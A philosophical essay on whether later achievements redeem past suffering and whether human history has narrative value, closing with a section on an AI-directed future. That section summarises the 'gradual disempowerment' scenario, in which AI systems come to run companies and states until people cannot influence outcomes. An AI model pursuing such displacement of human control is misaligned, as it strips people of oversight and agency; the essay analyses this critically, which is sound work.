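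Redemption is about how well a person's life went, which Rawls's argument about how institutions may treat people doesn't address. Someone could agree that it is wrong to sacrifice one person for another and still think that a later success improved the life of someone who died before it. Whether that is plausible depends on the person who died, so it helps to consider three people.

### A nurse, a slave and a child

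In Havana in 1901, the American nurse Clara Maass let infected mosquitoes bite her in an experiment testing whether a mild case of yellow fever could protect people against a severe one. She had a mild case, let mosquitoes bite her again that August, and died at twenty-five. Her death helped show that the method was too dangerous. Researchers developed an effective vaccine in the 1930s.

In the 1790s the commissioners in charge of building Washington hired enslaved men from their owners to quarry stone and saw timber for the city's public buildings, including the White House. The owners collected the wages. Imagine that one of these men, Isaac, cut stone for several years and died a slave. In 2009 the first Black president of the United States moved into the White House.

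Finally, imagine a girl called Rina, who died at four in the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people. The economist Amartya Sen saw the famine as a boy of nine, and later showed that people can starve even when there is enough food, because they can no longer afford it. His work has helped people understand how to prevent famines.

### Aims that succeed after death

Some people in the past wanted to work for the benefit of later generations, so they were not merely being used. Kant thought that human beings cannot be indifferent even to the remotest future of their species, especially when their own actions may bring a happier time sooner. If people worked for posterity and posterity flourished, they got something they wanted, even though they never knew it.

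We don't know how much Maass was thinking of future generations. She may have wanted protection for her own work on the wards, and the experimenters paid her. But if she did want to help protect other people from yellow fever, then on Kauppinen's account the vaccine could make her life better, because she had contributed to a worthwhile goal of her own. Her contribution was fairly small, since she helped to rule out a method that didn't work, so the benefit to her may be small too. It need not outweigh the fifty years she might otherwise have lived. A hedonist would say that the vaccine didn't benefit her at all, because she felt nothing after she died.

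Isaac also had aims. Suppose he hoped his grandchildren would be free, taught his son to read, and saved what he could towards buying the boy's freedom. When Congress ended slavery in Washington in 1862, something he had worked for came about. That could redeem some of the trouble he took for his family.

The city's success would not redeem Isaac's years in the quarry. Building Washington was the project of the commissioners and the owners. Isaac worked on it because they forced him to, and his owner took the wage. Treating the city's success as Isaac's own attributes his owner's goals to him. He may have taken pride in a well-cut block, the kind of pleasure in the work that Herzen's speaker had in mind. But he would have had any such pleasure at the time, whatever became of the city.

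Velleman thinks that a marriage's success is worth more to someone who struggled for it than to someone who only daydreamed about it. This counts against the claim that the Obamas' move into the White House in 2009 redeemed Isaac's suffering. Isaac would surely have been glad to know of it, but he didn't cut stone to bring about a Black presidency, and the news would have pleased a slave on a cotton plantation just as much.

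Rina wanted food and her mother. She had no goals that a theory of famine could advance. Perhaps her death was one of those that moved Sen, and perhaps other children lived because of what he learned, but it is hard to see how that could have made anything in Rina's own life go better.

### Do we owe it to the dead to continue?

On some moral views, human extinction would wrong nobody if everyone alive agreed to it, because people who will never exist can't complain. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that it would still wrong the dead. Past people gave up their lives, health and livelihoods for posterity, and extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile.

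Their main example is about a liver. Jeff is dying, and a stranger called Michael gives him part of his own, which will shorten Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Kaczmarek and Beard think he has wronged Michael. They propose a general rule:

*If someone goes beyond their duty at great cost to themselves, reasonably judging that this will enable another person to achieve a greater good, then it wrongs them if the other person fails to promote that good.*

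Finneron-Burns (2022) objects that it is unclear what it means to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. According to Kaczmarek and Beard's *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, she also argues that we can't betray the trust of people with whom we never made an agreement. If you give your neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will spend it on their children's education, they don't betray you by renovating their kitchen instead.

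Kaczmarek and Beard answer that the neighbours do betray you, though perhaps with a good enough excuse. You trusted them to respond to the reasons your gift gave them, and such trust doesn't require an agreement. They say that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so its benefits need never be complete. In their view, how much we owe the dead depends on how much more worthwhile we can make their sacrifice, what this would cost us, and how willing we are to bear such costs anyway, but we can't owe them a larger sacrifice than the one they made.

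The idea of degrees answers the objection that no clear line separates worthwhile sacrifices from wasted ones, but it also weakens the argument against extinction. If humanity chose to die out in 2100, everyone the yellow fever vaccine had saved would still have lived. Extinction would stop Maass's sacrifice from doing further good, but it would not undo the good already done. Someone who died defending a town in 1300 may have wanted the town to survive the winter, and it did. It is doubtful that he has a strong claim on us to continue humanity for another million years.

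Making a sacrifice more worthwhile is also different from giving the dead what they wanted. Suppose a missionary doctor hoped above all to convert his patients, but died of a fever he caught from them. His hospital has since saved thousands of people and converted nobody. Kaczmarek and Beard think we owe the dead attention to moral reasons rather than to their wishes, so they could count his sacrifice as very worthwhile even though he didn't get what he most wanted. Their argument therefore doesn't require later success to make his life better. We can wrong someone by wasting their gift even if the waste makes their life no worse.

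Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes future people would benefit from being brought into existence. Kaczmarek and Beard admit that they assume this, but say that only the dead have a complaint. They add that most of us are grateful to the people who prevented a nuclear war during the Cold War and to those who ended smallpox and slavery, although many of us would never have been born otherwise, and so are not better off than we would have been. This gratitude is some evidence that we see our existence as a benefit, though we may also be grateful for what these people did for our parents and grandparents.

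Gratitude makes sense towards Maass, and perhaps towards the people who fought slavery, but it seems the wrong response to Isaac's work in the quarry. Isaac never chose to give his labour, so it was not a sacrifice beyond his duty. If you discover that your watch was stolen from someone, you don't thank the victim for it. People who live with what slaves built may owe something to the slaves' descendants, because that labour was stolen.

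Rina didn't make a sacrifice either. But suppose her mother had died after giving most of her own food to Rina's older brother, who lived to seventy. If anything can redeem a death in a famine, his long life could redeem their mother's, because she gave up her food so that he would live, but it would do nothing to redeem Rina's.

### Parfit's bridge between lives

All this assumes a deep difference between one person's life and another's. The British philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference is less deep than we think. On his view, the psychological connections between Ana at twenty-five and Ana at forty are what matter. These include memories, intentions that the younger woman formed and the older one carries out, and lasting traits of character, and they can be stronger or weaker. No soul or other further fact makes the two the same person. Parfit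 wrote that when he came to believe this, other people seemed closer to him and his own death seemed less bad.

Similar connections can hold between people. If Marta grew up hearing about the bankruptcy and wanted to finish what her great-aunt Ana had begun, she carried on some of Ana's intentions. If such connections allow Ana's success at forty to redeem her failure at twenty-five, perhaps Marta's success can also redeem that failure, to a smaller degree.

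But Parfit's view can also be a reason to doubt redemption within a single life. He considers whether we may impose a burden on a child so that he will benefit more as an adult. If the child and the adult are only weakly connected, this is a little like burdening one person to benefit another. Someone who accepts Parfit's view could therefore conclude that Ana's success at forty did less for the young woman who went bankrupt than we had supposed. The similarity between one life and many lives does not show whether we were wrong to accept redemption within a life or wrong to doubt it across lives.

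Parfit thinks a chain of psychological connections amounts to continuity only if each link is strong, meaning that from one day to the next there are at least half as many direct connections as there are in nearly every actual person's life. Parents and children have far fewer than this, and people who live centuries apart have hardly any.

Maass has the best claim to a connection of this kind. Later researchers could know what she had done and share her aim, although they had none of her memories. Isaac's case is weaker. Michelle Obama, whose great-great-grandfather was a slave in South Carolina, said in 2016 that she woke up every morning in a house that slaves had built. She was thinking of men like Isaac, but nobody had passed on to her what he remembered or intended. Most people who have escaped famine since 1943 had no connection with Rina except being human.

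Rina's case is common. In most societies before modern medicine, about half of all children died before they grew up. Of the 117 billion people ever born, tens of billions therefore died as children, most of them too young to have worked for later generations or given anything up for them. When people describe history as humanity's long struggle towards a better life, they count these deaths among the hardships that humanity overcame, although the children who died did not overcome them.

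## Can human history have value as a story without a single protagonist?

Unlike Rina, many people left projects behind for others to finish, and some philosophers think this gives us a reason to want history to go on. Bennett (1978) wrote in *On maximizing happiness* that it would be a shame if the story stopped soon. He found it exciting, and it included "some long-term endeavours that aren't yet complete".

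Bennett thought that only the welfare of actual people counts, whether they live now or later, so he couldn't object that extinction would prevent future happiness. On this view, the happiness someone would have is no reason to bring them into existence. Many philosophers agree and still want humanity to survive, so a reason based on unfinished endeavours would be useful to them. But Knutzen reports that Bennett regarded his own wish as a personal preference, not one that others ought to share.

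We need to know where the story's value lies before we can treat the preference as a reason. The story might be good for humanity itself, or it might make the world better without being good for anyone. Its value might instead be the total meaning in individual lives, or it might belong to many smaller stories, such as those of a science or a people.

### Is anything good for humanity itself?

*What Is Group Well-Being?* (Wiland, 2022) describes four views of how a group's well-being relates to that of its members. Eliminativists think groups have no well-being. On the reductive view, we can calculate a group's well-being from its members' well-being. On the independent view, the two have nothing directly to do with each other, so a manufacturing firm might do well simply by making a lot of widgets. On the partial view, a group's well-being depends partly on its members' well-being and partly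 on something else, such as success in its mission. Wiland thinks different views may be right for different kinds of group.

The reductive view needs a formula, and the obvious ones don't work well. If we add up the members' well-being, a huge group of people who are barely well off can have a higher total than a billion people who are doing extremely well. Averaging has a different problem, which Ben Bradley illustrates with two groups of 100 people. In the first, everyone is at level 5. In the second, 99 people are at level −1 and one man, George, is at level 700. The second group has the higher average, 6.01, although everyone in it except George is unhappy.

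Perhaps there is a better formula, and it might even favour a history in which each generation does better than the last. But on any reductive view, humanity's good is a way of describing how people are doing. Extinction could be bad for humanity in this sense without having any victim besides the people.

On the other two views that allow groups to have well-being, humanity would need something of its own to succeed or fail at. Wiland imagines people waiting for a Walmart to open. Each of them could be better or worse off, but he doesn't think the group could be. Humanity is much larger, but it has no more of a mission than this group does.

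The usual objection to group well-being is that only conscious things can do well or badly, and groups aren't conscious. Takahashi (2026), in *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement*, replies that many theories of well-being don't require consciousness. If doing well means getting what one wants, a charity with aims of its own can do well without feeling anything. A company that raises salaries and dividends for no good reason makes its employees and shareholders better off, but may itself be worse off.

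Takahashi suggests the weaker rule that something can have well-being only if it has the capacity for consciousness or has a part with well-being. Humanity meets this condition because people are parts of it, but so does a queue outside Walmart, and meeting the condition isn't enough to show that a thing has well-being. Takahashi's positive argument depends on a group having desires or achievements of its own, and it covers only organised groups with some way of making decisions. *The Good Life & Group Agents* (2025), a dissertation, also limits its account to group agents. So even the philosophers who take group well-being seriously give little reason to think that humanity has any.

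If people can benefit directly from the success of a group they belong to, humanity's later successes might benefit the dead. Wiland asks whether people can benefit in this way, and gives an example from college cross-country running. Each team has seven runners, but only the fastest five normally count towards its score. Arkansas beats Brigham Young University, and the sixth runners on the two teams finish in the same time. Suppose the Brigham Young runner grew up supporting Arkansas and is just as pleased with the result as the Arkansas runner. Wiland still finds it plausible that the Arkansas runner benefits in a way that the Brigham Young runner doesn't, because the Arkansas runner belongs to the winning team.

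If humanity were like a team, its later success might be good even for Rina, just because she was a member. But the Arkansas runner joined her team and ran the race. Wiland also allows that a group's success may benefit only members who care about the group, and a starving four-year-old girl doesn't care whether humanity succeeds.

### Unfinished business

Knutzen's account relies on telic projects and doesn't require humanity to benefit. A telic project has a definable goal that people can get closer to or reach. He thinks science is one because it aims at a systematic understanding of nature, but art isn't because it has no goal by which we could measure progress. Picasso reportedly said after visiting the cave paintings at Lascaux that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years.

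Knutzen distinguishes progress-value, the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal, from perpetuation-value, the value of continuing something good, such as friendship or the making of art. Mathematics offers examples of both. In about 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians spent more than 350 years getting closer to a proof, and Andrew Wiles completed one in 1994. After that, nobody could make further progress towards proving the theorem, but people could go on enjoying the proof for as long as humanity existed.

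The goal has to be worth reaching. A species that had spent ten thousand years counting blades of grass would have no reason to finish just because it had started. Knutzen also thinks that the reasons to keep history going must come from goals such as knowledge, not from demands of justice. Extinction would satisfy the demand that nobody go hungry, but it would not achieve the goal of learning whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe.

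Knutzen uses a relay race to explain how people can share in a success that they don't live to see. When the last runner crosses the line, the whole team wins. Knutzen imagines a race with so many runners that it takes several lifetimes. The early runners are dead by the end, but they did as much to win it as anyone. In the same way, Sophie Germain, who made important progress on Fermat's claim in the early nineteenth century, shares in its proof.

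But Knutzen doesn't think the project matters mainly because we get a share in it. It would be narcissistic to look forward to humanity's achievements and care most about our own small part in them. Someone who failed physics at school can still hope that people, whoever they are, will one day understand how the forces of nature fit together. Knutzen is also sceptical of the debts to the dead that Kaczmarek and Beard describe, and his account doesn't depend on them.

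A reviewer asked Knutzen whose business is unfinished, since for much of the history of science only privileged people in a few cultures could take part, sometimes at the expense of other people's projects. Knutzen answers that "humanity's business" means all human business of the right kind, whatever that turns out to be. A project doesn't have to belong to everyone for its interruption to be a loss. Science has wide appeal and may be open to everyone, at least in aspiration. If two worthwhile projects conflict, we need a theory of justice to choose between them, but both can still be worth finishing.

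This is a fair answer to the question of value, but it makes the relay race a worse comparison. Hans Sloane, whose collections became the basis of the British Museum, paid for them partly with income from sugar plantations in Jamaica. The enslaved people who cut the cane contributed to natural history, but it would be perverse to congratulate them as members of the team. Knutzen can exclude them because he says people gain a share through "appropriate participation". But then scientific progress may be good for the world even though many of the people who made it possible have no share in it.

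Knutzen thinks progress of this kind makes history meaningful, and that collective meaningfulness isn't the sum of the meaning in people's lives. If all cultural progress had stopped a million years from now, people could still have friends, make art and marvel at the quantum world. Their lives would be full of meaning, but history would no longer be progressing. He also separates meaningfulness from welfare. Humanity might last a million years with little new culture, or a hundred thousand years in which it finishes science and reaches its full potential. If the population and average welfare are the same in both, the first future contains ten times as much welfare, but Knutzen thinks the second is more meaningful and that this is some reason to choose it.

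Nine hundred thousand years of good lives is a lot to give up to finish science, and I doubt many people would do it. Knutzen doesn't say how to weigh meaning against welfare, and he admits that the question is difficult. He argues that something can count in favour of a future even if it is almost always outweighed.

### The chain of lights

Knutzen raises the main objection to his own view with an example. People all over the Earth pass a light from one to the next, making a pattern that would look beautiful from space. Nobody will ever be in space to see it, and the people holding the lights get nothing out of it. We should agree that this is pointless, and the progress of science may be pointless in the same way if its value doesn't come from the welfare it brings.

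He has some sympathy for this worry, but he replies that someone who dismisses everything that doesn't increase welfare has assumed that only welfare matters, which he denies. He also points out several differences. People who do science pursue something of genuine value and achieve it together, and taking part can give meaning to their lives. Other people can understand the project, identify with it and hope that it succeeds.

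Some of these differences help him less than others. If taking part gives meaning to a physicist's life, that is plausibly good for the physicist, as Knutzen accepts, so a welfarist can count it too. He could make more of the fact that people can complete a pattern of lights without anyone seeing it, whereas completing science requires at least one person to understand the pattern of nature.

But this may show only that knowledge is valuable, however people come by it. To find out whether the story adds value, we can compare two histories that both end with people in the year 3000 who understand nature completely. In the first, they complete work that their ancestors had carried on for centuries. In the second, they find the whole theory in a library that aliens left on the Moon, and their ancestors' work turns out to have been useless. The people of 3000 know the same things and are equally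 happy in both histories. The earlier scientists also felt the same in both, because they died before anyone found the library.

The first history seems better to me, even if I don't think of humanity as a protagonist. Kauppinen could explain this preference by saying that the first history is better for the earlier scientists, since their efforts helped achieve a goal they cared about. If we try to remove this benefit by supposing that none of them cared about the goal, it is much less clear that the first history is better. So the example supports the view that connections across generations matter, but it doesn't show that they matter impersonally.

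### Fifty years or five thousand

In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* (2025), the philosopher Michal Masny works out what follows if collective meaningfulness is like the meaningfulness of a single life. Masny uses Susan Wolf's account of meaning in life, on which a project gives a person's life meaning if it is objectively valuable, the person cares about it enough, and they actively engage in it instead of just admiring it.

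Masny points out that not all of the projects Wolf includes, such as creating art, adding to knowledge, and improving the lives of people and animals, can be completed. People can't finish art as a whole, though they can finish a single work such as the Sagrada Família, the church in Barcelona begun in 1882. Most countries have outlawed slavery, but people still practise it secretly, and even keeping the present laws in force takes constant effort. So if collective meaning works as Wolf says individual meaning does, people would have a reason to continue history even after scientists had explained everything.

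A species that had never started any projects would also have a reason to survive, as long as it could be expected to start some worthwhile ones. Knutzen accepts that if humans had never taken on telic projects, extinction would leave no business unfinished, and he would need some other reason to regret it. Masny compares such a species to the character Wolf calls the Blob, who lives in a state of "hazy passivity". We would tell the Blob to take something up, not that he has nothing to lose because he has never tried anything.

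Masny's last objection is about time. Knutzen thinks his account is historical in a way that the welfare account isn't. Someone who wants as much welfare as possible should prefer a single enormous happy generation to a trillion smaller ones if the total is larger. Masny compares two futures in which people finish science with the same amount of work. In one it takes five decades, through the hard work of billions rather than a fluke, and in the other it takes five thousand years. For example, two billion people might work on it at any one time in the short version and twenty million in the long one, for a total of a hundred billion years of work in each. He thinks these futures are equally meaningful, other things being equal.

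I think he is right about this. Later discoveries can depend on earlier ones just as much when they come a week apart as a century apart. The long version passes the work through more generations, but it isn't obvious why that should be better. Many of the younger people who started the short version would live to see the end, while nearly all of the roughly two hundred generations in the long version would die without learning how it came out. Herzen's speaker, who complained that the caryatids never got to dance, would surely choose the five decades.

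Masny allows that a history of small steps might be better than one giant leap. But someone who cares only about welfare could also say that it is better to spread happy lives over a longer time. Both accounts need a further claim to give them a special connection with history.

The comparison with Wolf raises a further difficulty that Masny doesn't discuss. Wolf requires the person to care about the project, and humanity as a whole doesn't care about anything. Knutzen suggests in a note that it may be enough that sufficiently many people find the project meaningful, just as a person's life can be meaningful even if they are sometimes bored. But when a doctor is bored on Monday and absorbed in her work on Tuesday, the same doctor has both attitudes. If a million physicists care about finishing physics and eight billion other people don't, it seems more natural to say that the project is meaningful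 for the physicists than for humanity.

Dropping the requirement altogether seems wrong for history, even though the philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a life can be meaningful when the person isn't attracted to what they do. Suppose a government forces people to finish physics. They hate the work, nobody is interested in the results, and in the end a few officials understand the theory and file it away. The project has reached its goal, but it would be strange to say that it made history meaningful.

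Masny concludes that if collective meaningfulness resembles meaning in an individual's life, Knutzen is wrong about several of its features. If Knutzen is right about those features, collective meaning is too unlike individual meaning for him to support it by comparing the two. Masny doesn't claim to have shown that collective meaningfulness exists.

### Adding up meaningful lives

Perhaps humanity's meaning comes entirely from individual lives. Trisel (2016), in *Human Extinction, Narrative Ending, and Meaning of Life*, defends this view in reply to the philosopher Joshua Seachris, who argues that a worldview can work like a story. The naturalist version of that story, which leaves out God, covers how life began, whether it means anything and how it will end.

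Seachris says a story can end by simply stopping, by reaching its purpose, or by reaching closure, which means resolving its main conflicts. He thinks the Christian story provides a purpose and closure, while the naturalist story just stops, with everyone dead. He argues that the ending matters now because a bad ending spoils what comes before it. If you knew that your relationship with someone would end badly, you would enjoy it less today. Trisel accepts the relationship example but replies that we know only that humanity will end, not that it will end badly.

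Trisel then asks how humanity could have any meaning without God. Holists think humanity has a meaning of its own that isn't reducible to the meaning in people's lives. If humanity just has this meaning, holists have to explain where it came from. If humanity earns it, they have to explain how, which is difficult if humanity can't think, act or have intentions. Trisel prefers individualism, the view that the meaning of humanity is the sum of the meaning in its members' lives. People add meaning to their own lives by doing worthwhile things, and this adds meaning to humanity "from the bottom-up".

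This requires that meaning can be added up, at least in principle. Metz says that for all he knows, his life so far has been more pleasant than Emily Dickinson's but less meaningful than Albert Einstein's. If such comparisons make sense, Trisel sees no reason why we couldn't add the amounts of meaning. Peter Baumann doubts that the comparisons can be precise.

Even with precise numbers, summing the meaning of individual lives has the same fault as summing their well-being. Suppose the 117 billion people born so far had lives with an average meaning of 1.5, for a total of 175.5 billion. A different humanity of 200 billion people with an average of 1 would total 200 billion, so it would count as more meaningful even though the typical life in it would be less so.

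A sum also can't have an ending, only a stopping point, because the total is the same whatever order the lives come in. The final balance of a bank account, for example, doesn't resolve anything that happened in the account earlier.

Yet Trisel wants humanity to have a good ending. In the ending he hopes for, human beings last a long time and then die out through no fault of their own. By then they have discovered how life began and found a theory of everything. They know that their works will disappear with them, but they don't mind, because they made those works for human beings. They have also learned to accept their mortality and other limits, which they had struggled with from the beginning. Trisel thinks this acceptance would resolve the main conflict in the story.

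He is persuasive about the works. Losing a cure for cancer within a year of finding it is a tragedy if humanity lasts another 100,000 years, but if the cure is lost when humanity dies out, nobody needs it any more.

I find the acceptance much less persuasive as an ending. The people who struggled with mortality at the beginning are not the people who accept it at the end. Epicurus was already teaching in about 300 BC that death is nothing to us, but children born after him still had to learn that they would die and decide how they felt about it. Acceptance can't be passed down to later generations the way a proof can, because each person has to come to terms with death for themselves. Trisel could say that the last people's acceptance would add meaning to their lives, and therefore to the total, but it would add just as much if they had lived in the Middle Ages instead of at the end of history.

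Trisel can therefore appeal to the sum or to the ending, but the sum is no reason to think that the ending is special. He mentions Noël Carroll's observation that soap operas and histories of nations have large, expanding middles and no closure. Human history seems more like these than like a novel.

### Many smaller stories

Some parts of history do have closure, as when a group pursues a goal and reaches it. In May 1787 twelve men met in London and formed a committee to end the British slave trade. Over the next twenty years they and their allies collected evidence, published pamphlets and organised petitions, and in 1807 Parliament banned the trade. Human history contains this story whether or not humanity as a whole has one.

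A people can also be a protagonist, though less clearly. In 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up what was left of Poland, and there was no independent Polish state for most of the next 123 years. Many Poles went on telling their history as the history of a "we", as Carr requires, and many wanted the state back. Risings in 1830 and 1863 failed. When Poland became independent in 1918, those failures became part of a story that ended in success. On Kauppinen's account, this success could even be good for someone who died fighting for independence in 1863. The Polish case also fits his suggestion that people can share in the success of a group they identify with, as some gay men may have done when society came to accept them.

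The story of a science doesn't centre on an organisation or a people. The mathematicians who worked on Fermat's claim never formed a group agent, and most of them never met. But they could read one another's work, they were trying to solve the same problem, and many of them would have understood the solution. Their story therefore has more unity than humanity's, even if we don't call mathematics a protagonist.

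We can keep much of Knutzen's account if we locate the value in stories like these. He already allows that a project can matter without being universally shared, and Bennett spoke of endeavours in the plural. Extinction would then be bad partly because it would interrupt a great many projects at once. Similarly, an earthquake that destroys a city ends thousands of careers and courtships, and we can regret those losses without treating the city as a single protagonist.

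The smaller stories don't combine into one success, however. In November 1918, as Poland was recovering its independence, Ukrainians in Lviv proclaimed their own state, which Polish forces had defeated by the following July. The war helped to complete the Polish national project but interrupted the Ukrainian one. Some projects are also better left unfinished, such as the Nazi conquest of Europe, which would have been cut short if everyone had died in 1941.

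This account also gives only a limited reason to want extinction to come later. People start new projects all the time, so whenever humanity dies out, some will probably be incomplete. Extinction in the year 50,000 may interrupt as many projects as extinction in 2100 would. The later date is better because more projects will have succeeded by then, and perhaps because some of the largest, such as physics, will be finished. Someone who prefers the later date for these reasons is counting completed stories, and no longer cares especially about the story that extinction would cut short.

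### Survival without a plot

Lenman denies that it matters impersonally when humanity dies out. One objection is that humanity and its works are good in themselves, so more of them would be better. Lenman replies, in a passage Trisel quotes, that it may be good that great works of music and literature exist, but it isn't obvious that they "contribute more value by being longer".

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the human story gets better just by continuing, but a weaker reply to Bennett. Charles Dickens died in 1870 with half of *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* written. Some readers want the other half, but not because they think long novels are better. Dickens had an ending in mind, though, and nobody has one for history. The comparison works for projects such as the proof of Fermat's claim, where people knew what would count as finishing, but works badly for human history as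 a whole.

Extinction can still matter from a "generation-centered" perspective, a term that *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (Trisel, 2004) uses in describing Lenman's view. People want successors who will remember them and value their work. Trisel thinks writers on extinction exaggerate how common or important this wish is. William Faulkner said that a writer wants to leave a scratch on the wall of oblivion for someone to see a thousand years later, but a person who delivers the mail or looks after hospital patients may not have that ambition. People can also do most of what they want to do before they die.

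The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks we depend on future generations more than we realise. He asks you to imagine that you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He thinks many of the things you care about would then matter less to you. For example, you might see less point in looking for a cure for cancer if nobody would be alive to use it. Trisel reports Kauppinen's reply that most projects need humanity to last only for a certain time. If your project needs a hundred years, an asteroid in the year 50,000 doesn't make it less worthwhile.

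Scheffler values the survival of humanity without requiring it to have a plot. According to Knutzen, he thinks people are attached to a particular way of life with a history and a culture, and that to value something is partly to want it to last. A person who loves choral singing wants there to be choirs in the future, but doesn't have to want the singing to improve. This attachment doesn't require culture to keep changing. Scheffler knows that people also take part in projects that aim at progress, but these aren't central to his explanation.

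Johann Frick thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake, somewhat as natural wonders and great works of art are, and that the right response to this value is to keep humanity going. His view doesn't require human history to have a plot either. Nor does it commit him to saying that humanity benefits from surviving, since people can have good reasons to preserve a cathedral without thinking that the cathedral would be better off.

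These accounts differ about what extinction would destroy in three imaginary worlds. In the first, people are halfway through science. In the second, they have reached all their long-term goals and still make art. In the third, they are contented and have never started a long-term project.

| Account | Science half finished | All goals reached, art continues | No long-term projects yet |
|---|---|---|---|
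| Knutzen | unfinished projects | nothing | nothing |
| Masny, following Wolf | meaningful projects | meaningful projects | the chance to start some |
| Scheffler | a way of life people care about | a way of life people care about | a way of life people care about |
| Frick | something valuable in itself | something valuable in itself | something valuable in itself |

The two empty cells are not a problem for Knutzen's account, because he offers it as only part of the explanation of why extinction would be bad. Someone could accept it together with Scheffler's or Frick's. But the accounts have different implications for change. If people could finish science only by giving up most of the customs and arts they now love, they would have a reason to go ahead on Knutzen's account and a reason to stay as they are on Scheffler's.

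## Would a future directed by AI make the human story worse?

If unfinished projects such as science give people a reason to keep history going, it matters whether they have to finish these projects themselves. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do some of the work. They may one day do nearly all of it, and run most companies and governments as well. Some people who dislike this prospect say that such a future would no longer be our story, even if everyone in it lived well. We can set out their argument like this:

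1. Human history has narrative value.
2. Part of that value depends on human beings being the authors of what happens.
3. If AI systems directed the future, human beings would no longer be its authors.
4. So a future directed by AI would be worse in one respect than a future directed by people, even if people's welfare were the same in both.

Even if a future directed by AI made the human story worse, it could still be much better overall. During the twenty-year campaign against the British slave trade, British ships carried hundreds of thousands more people into slavery. If a machine could have persuaded Parliament to end the trade in 1787, any decent person would have switched it on, even though there would then have been no long campaign to admire.

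The phrase "the same welfare" also needs care. On Kauppinen's account, achievement is part of what makes a life go well, so people who achieve less can have equal welfare only if they have more of something else. It is simpler to suppose that people in both futures are equally healthy, happy and fond of one another, and to ask whether one future still lacks something. A hedonist will say it doesn't and reject the first premise.

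Other people's answers depend on where they think the story's value lies.

| Where the value lies | Does history have narrative value? | Does it depend on human authors? | Would AI direction end human authorship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In what is good for humanity itself | No, since humanity seems to have no good of its own | It would, if humanity had projects of its own | No, since humanity was never a single author |
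| In the world, without being good for anyone | Perhaps | Perhaps, but reaching the goal may matter more than who reaches it | Yes, if many people's influence counts as authorship |
| In the sum of the meaning in people's lives | Only within lives, since a sum ignores the order of history | Yes, since people give their lives meaning by what they do | Partly, since people could still direct their own lives |
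| In many smaller stories | Yes | Yes, in stories about what people achieve | In some stories |

Every account weakens at least one of the three premises. The argument is strongest if the value lies in many smaller stories, but then it applies to only some of them. For example, AI systems could take over the search for new medicines without affecting the story of a village choir.

### Was there ever an author to displace?

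The third premise assumes that history now has human authors. Hannah Arendt argues in *The Human Condition* (1958) that it has none. People always act among others with their own aims, so what they start almost never turns out as they intended. Each person begins a life story by speaking and acting, and is its "actor and sufferer", "but nobody is its author". An author, in her sense, makes up a story and decides how it turns out, as a playwright does. Ana's life had no such author, because neither she nor the bank decided that her bankruptcy would lead to a cooperative.

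Arendt thinks history has many actors and speakers but no author. She calls mankind "an abstraction which never can become an active agent". In her view, philosophers were puzzled that people had caused events nobody had planned, so they invented a planner behind the scenes. Plato imagined a god pulling the strings, and later thinkers wrote of Providence, the invisible hand or the world spirit.

If Arendt is right, AI cannot end human authorship of history, because humans have never been its authors. Many AI systems getting in one another's way wouldn't be its authors either. A single system that could determine every outcome would come much closer to being history's first author.

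This is a serious objection, but we can avoid it by using a weaker definition of "author". Ana was partly the author of her life if that means only that her choices shaped how it went. Arendt would call Ana an actor, and Arendt's account explains why being one matters. Arendt notes that Greek and Latin each had two verbs for acting, one for beginning something and one for carrying it through. Even a leader can only begin something, and depends on others to join in and finish it. People who could neither begin anything nor join in would still be part of the story, but only as sufferers, the people to whom things happen, even if they were very comfortable.

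The argument therefore does not need authors in Arendt's sense. Its second premise becomes the claim that part of history's value depends on people being actors in it as well as sufferers, and its third becomes the claim that AI direction would leave them almost entirely sufferers.

### Many people's influence and none

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose this role without any AI system seizing power. It argues that economies, states and cultures broadly serve people today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems depend on people to keep running. A café, for example, sells you coffee because you have money, which you probably have because somebody needs your work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per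 cent of spending, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for over a century.

Nobody designed this arrangement, and it has allowed terrible things. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst societies relied on human beings, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. If AI systems did the work more cheaply, this limit would disappear. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to one that didn't. People could go on voting and shopping, but their choices would have less effect. Eventually they would be disempowered, which Kulveit and colleagues define as being unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

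This answers much of Arendt's objection. A path that people have worn across a field has no author, but it runs where it does because hundreds of people wanted to reach the station. If the station moved, they would wear a new one. If a machine paved the field to suit delivery robots, the walkers would lose something, even though none of them had designed the path. On Collins's view, a group can have abilities without being an agent, so humanity could likewise lose its ability to change course without ever having been one.

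Much the same loss may occur even if humans direct the AI, however. Suppose twelve executives tell the AI systems what to do, and everyone else has no influence. This future has human authors, so the original argument gives no reason to object to it. Yet for nearly everyone it would be much like a future in which the systems decided for themselves. People seem to be afraid of losing their share in shaping events, and other people can take that from them too. Isaac, who cut stone for the public buildings in Washington, had hardly any such share even without AI.

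The objection to a future directed by AI may not be about stories. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder version of their scenario in which people remain as well off as they are now. They still regard it as an enormous loss of human potential, because people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen. But someone could object to this purely because they value freedom, since a man in a comfortable prison has lost something important whatever shape his life story takes.

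To separate freedom from authorship, suppose everybody freely agrees to let AI systems run things, and people can take back control at any time but never do. They have kept their freedom but given up most of their part in shaping events. This is still a little sad, and that sadness is the best evidence that authorship matters to a story's value. But it is much less disturbing than the prison, which suggests that the argument from lost authorship is persuasive mainly because of concern about freedom.

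We don't know how likely any of this is. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, people might keep their influence because companies and governments still needed them. A stall would make disempowerment less likely, but disempowerment would be no better if it happened.

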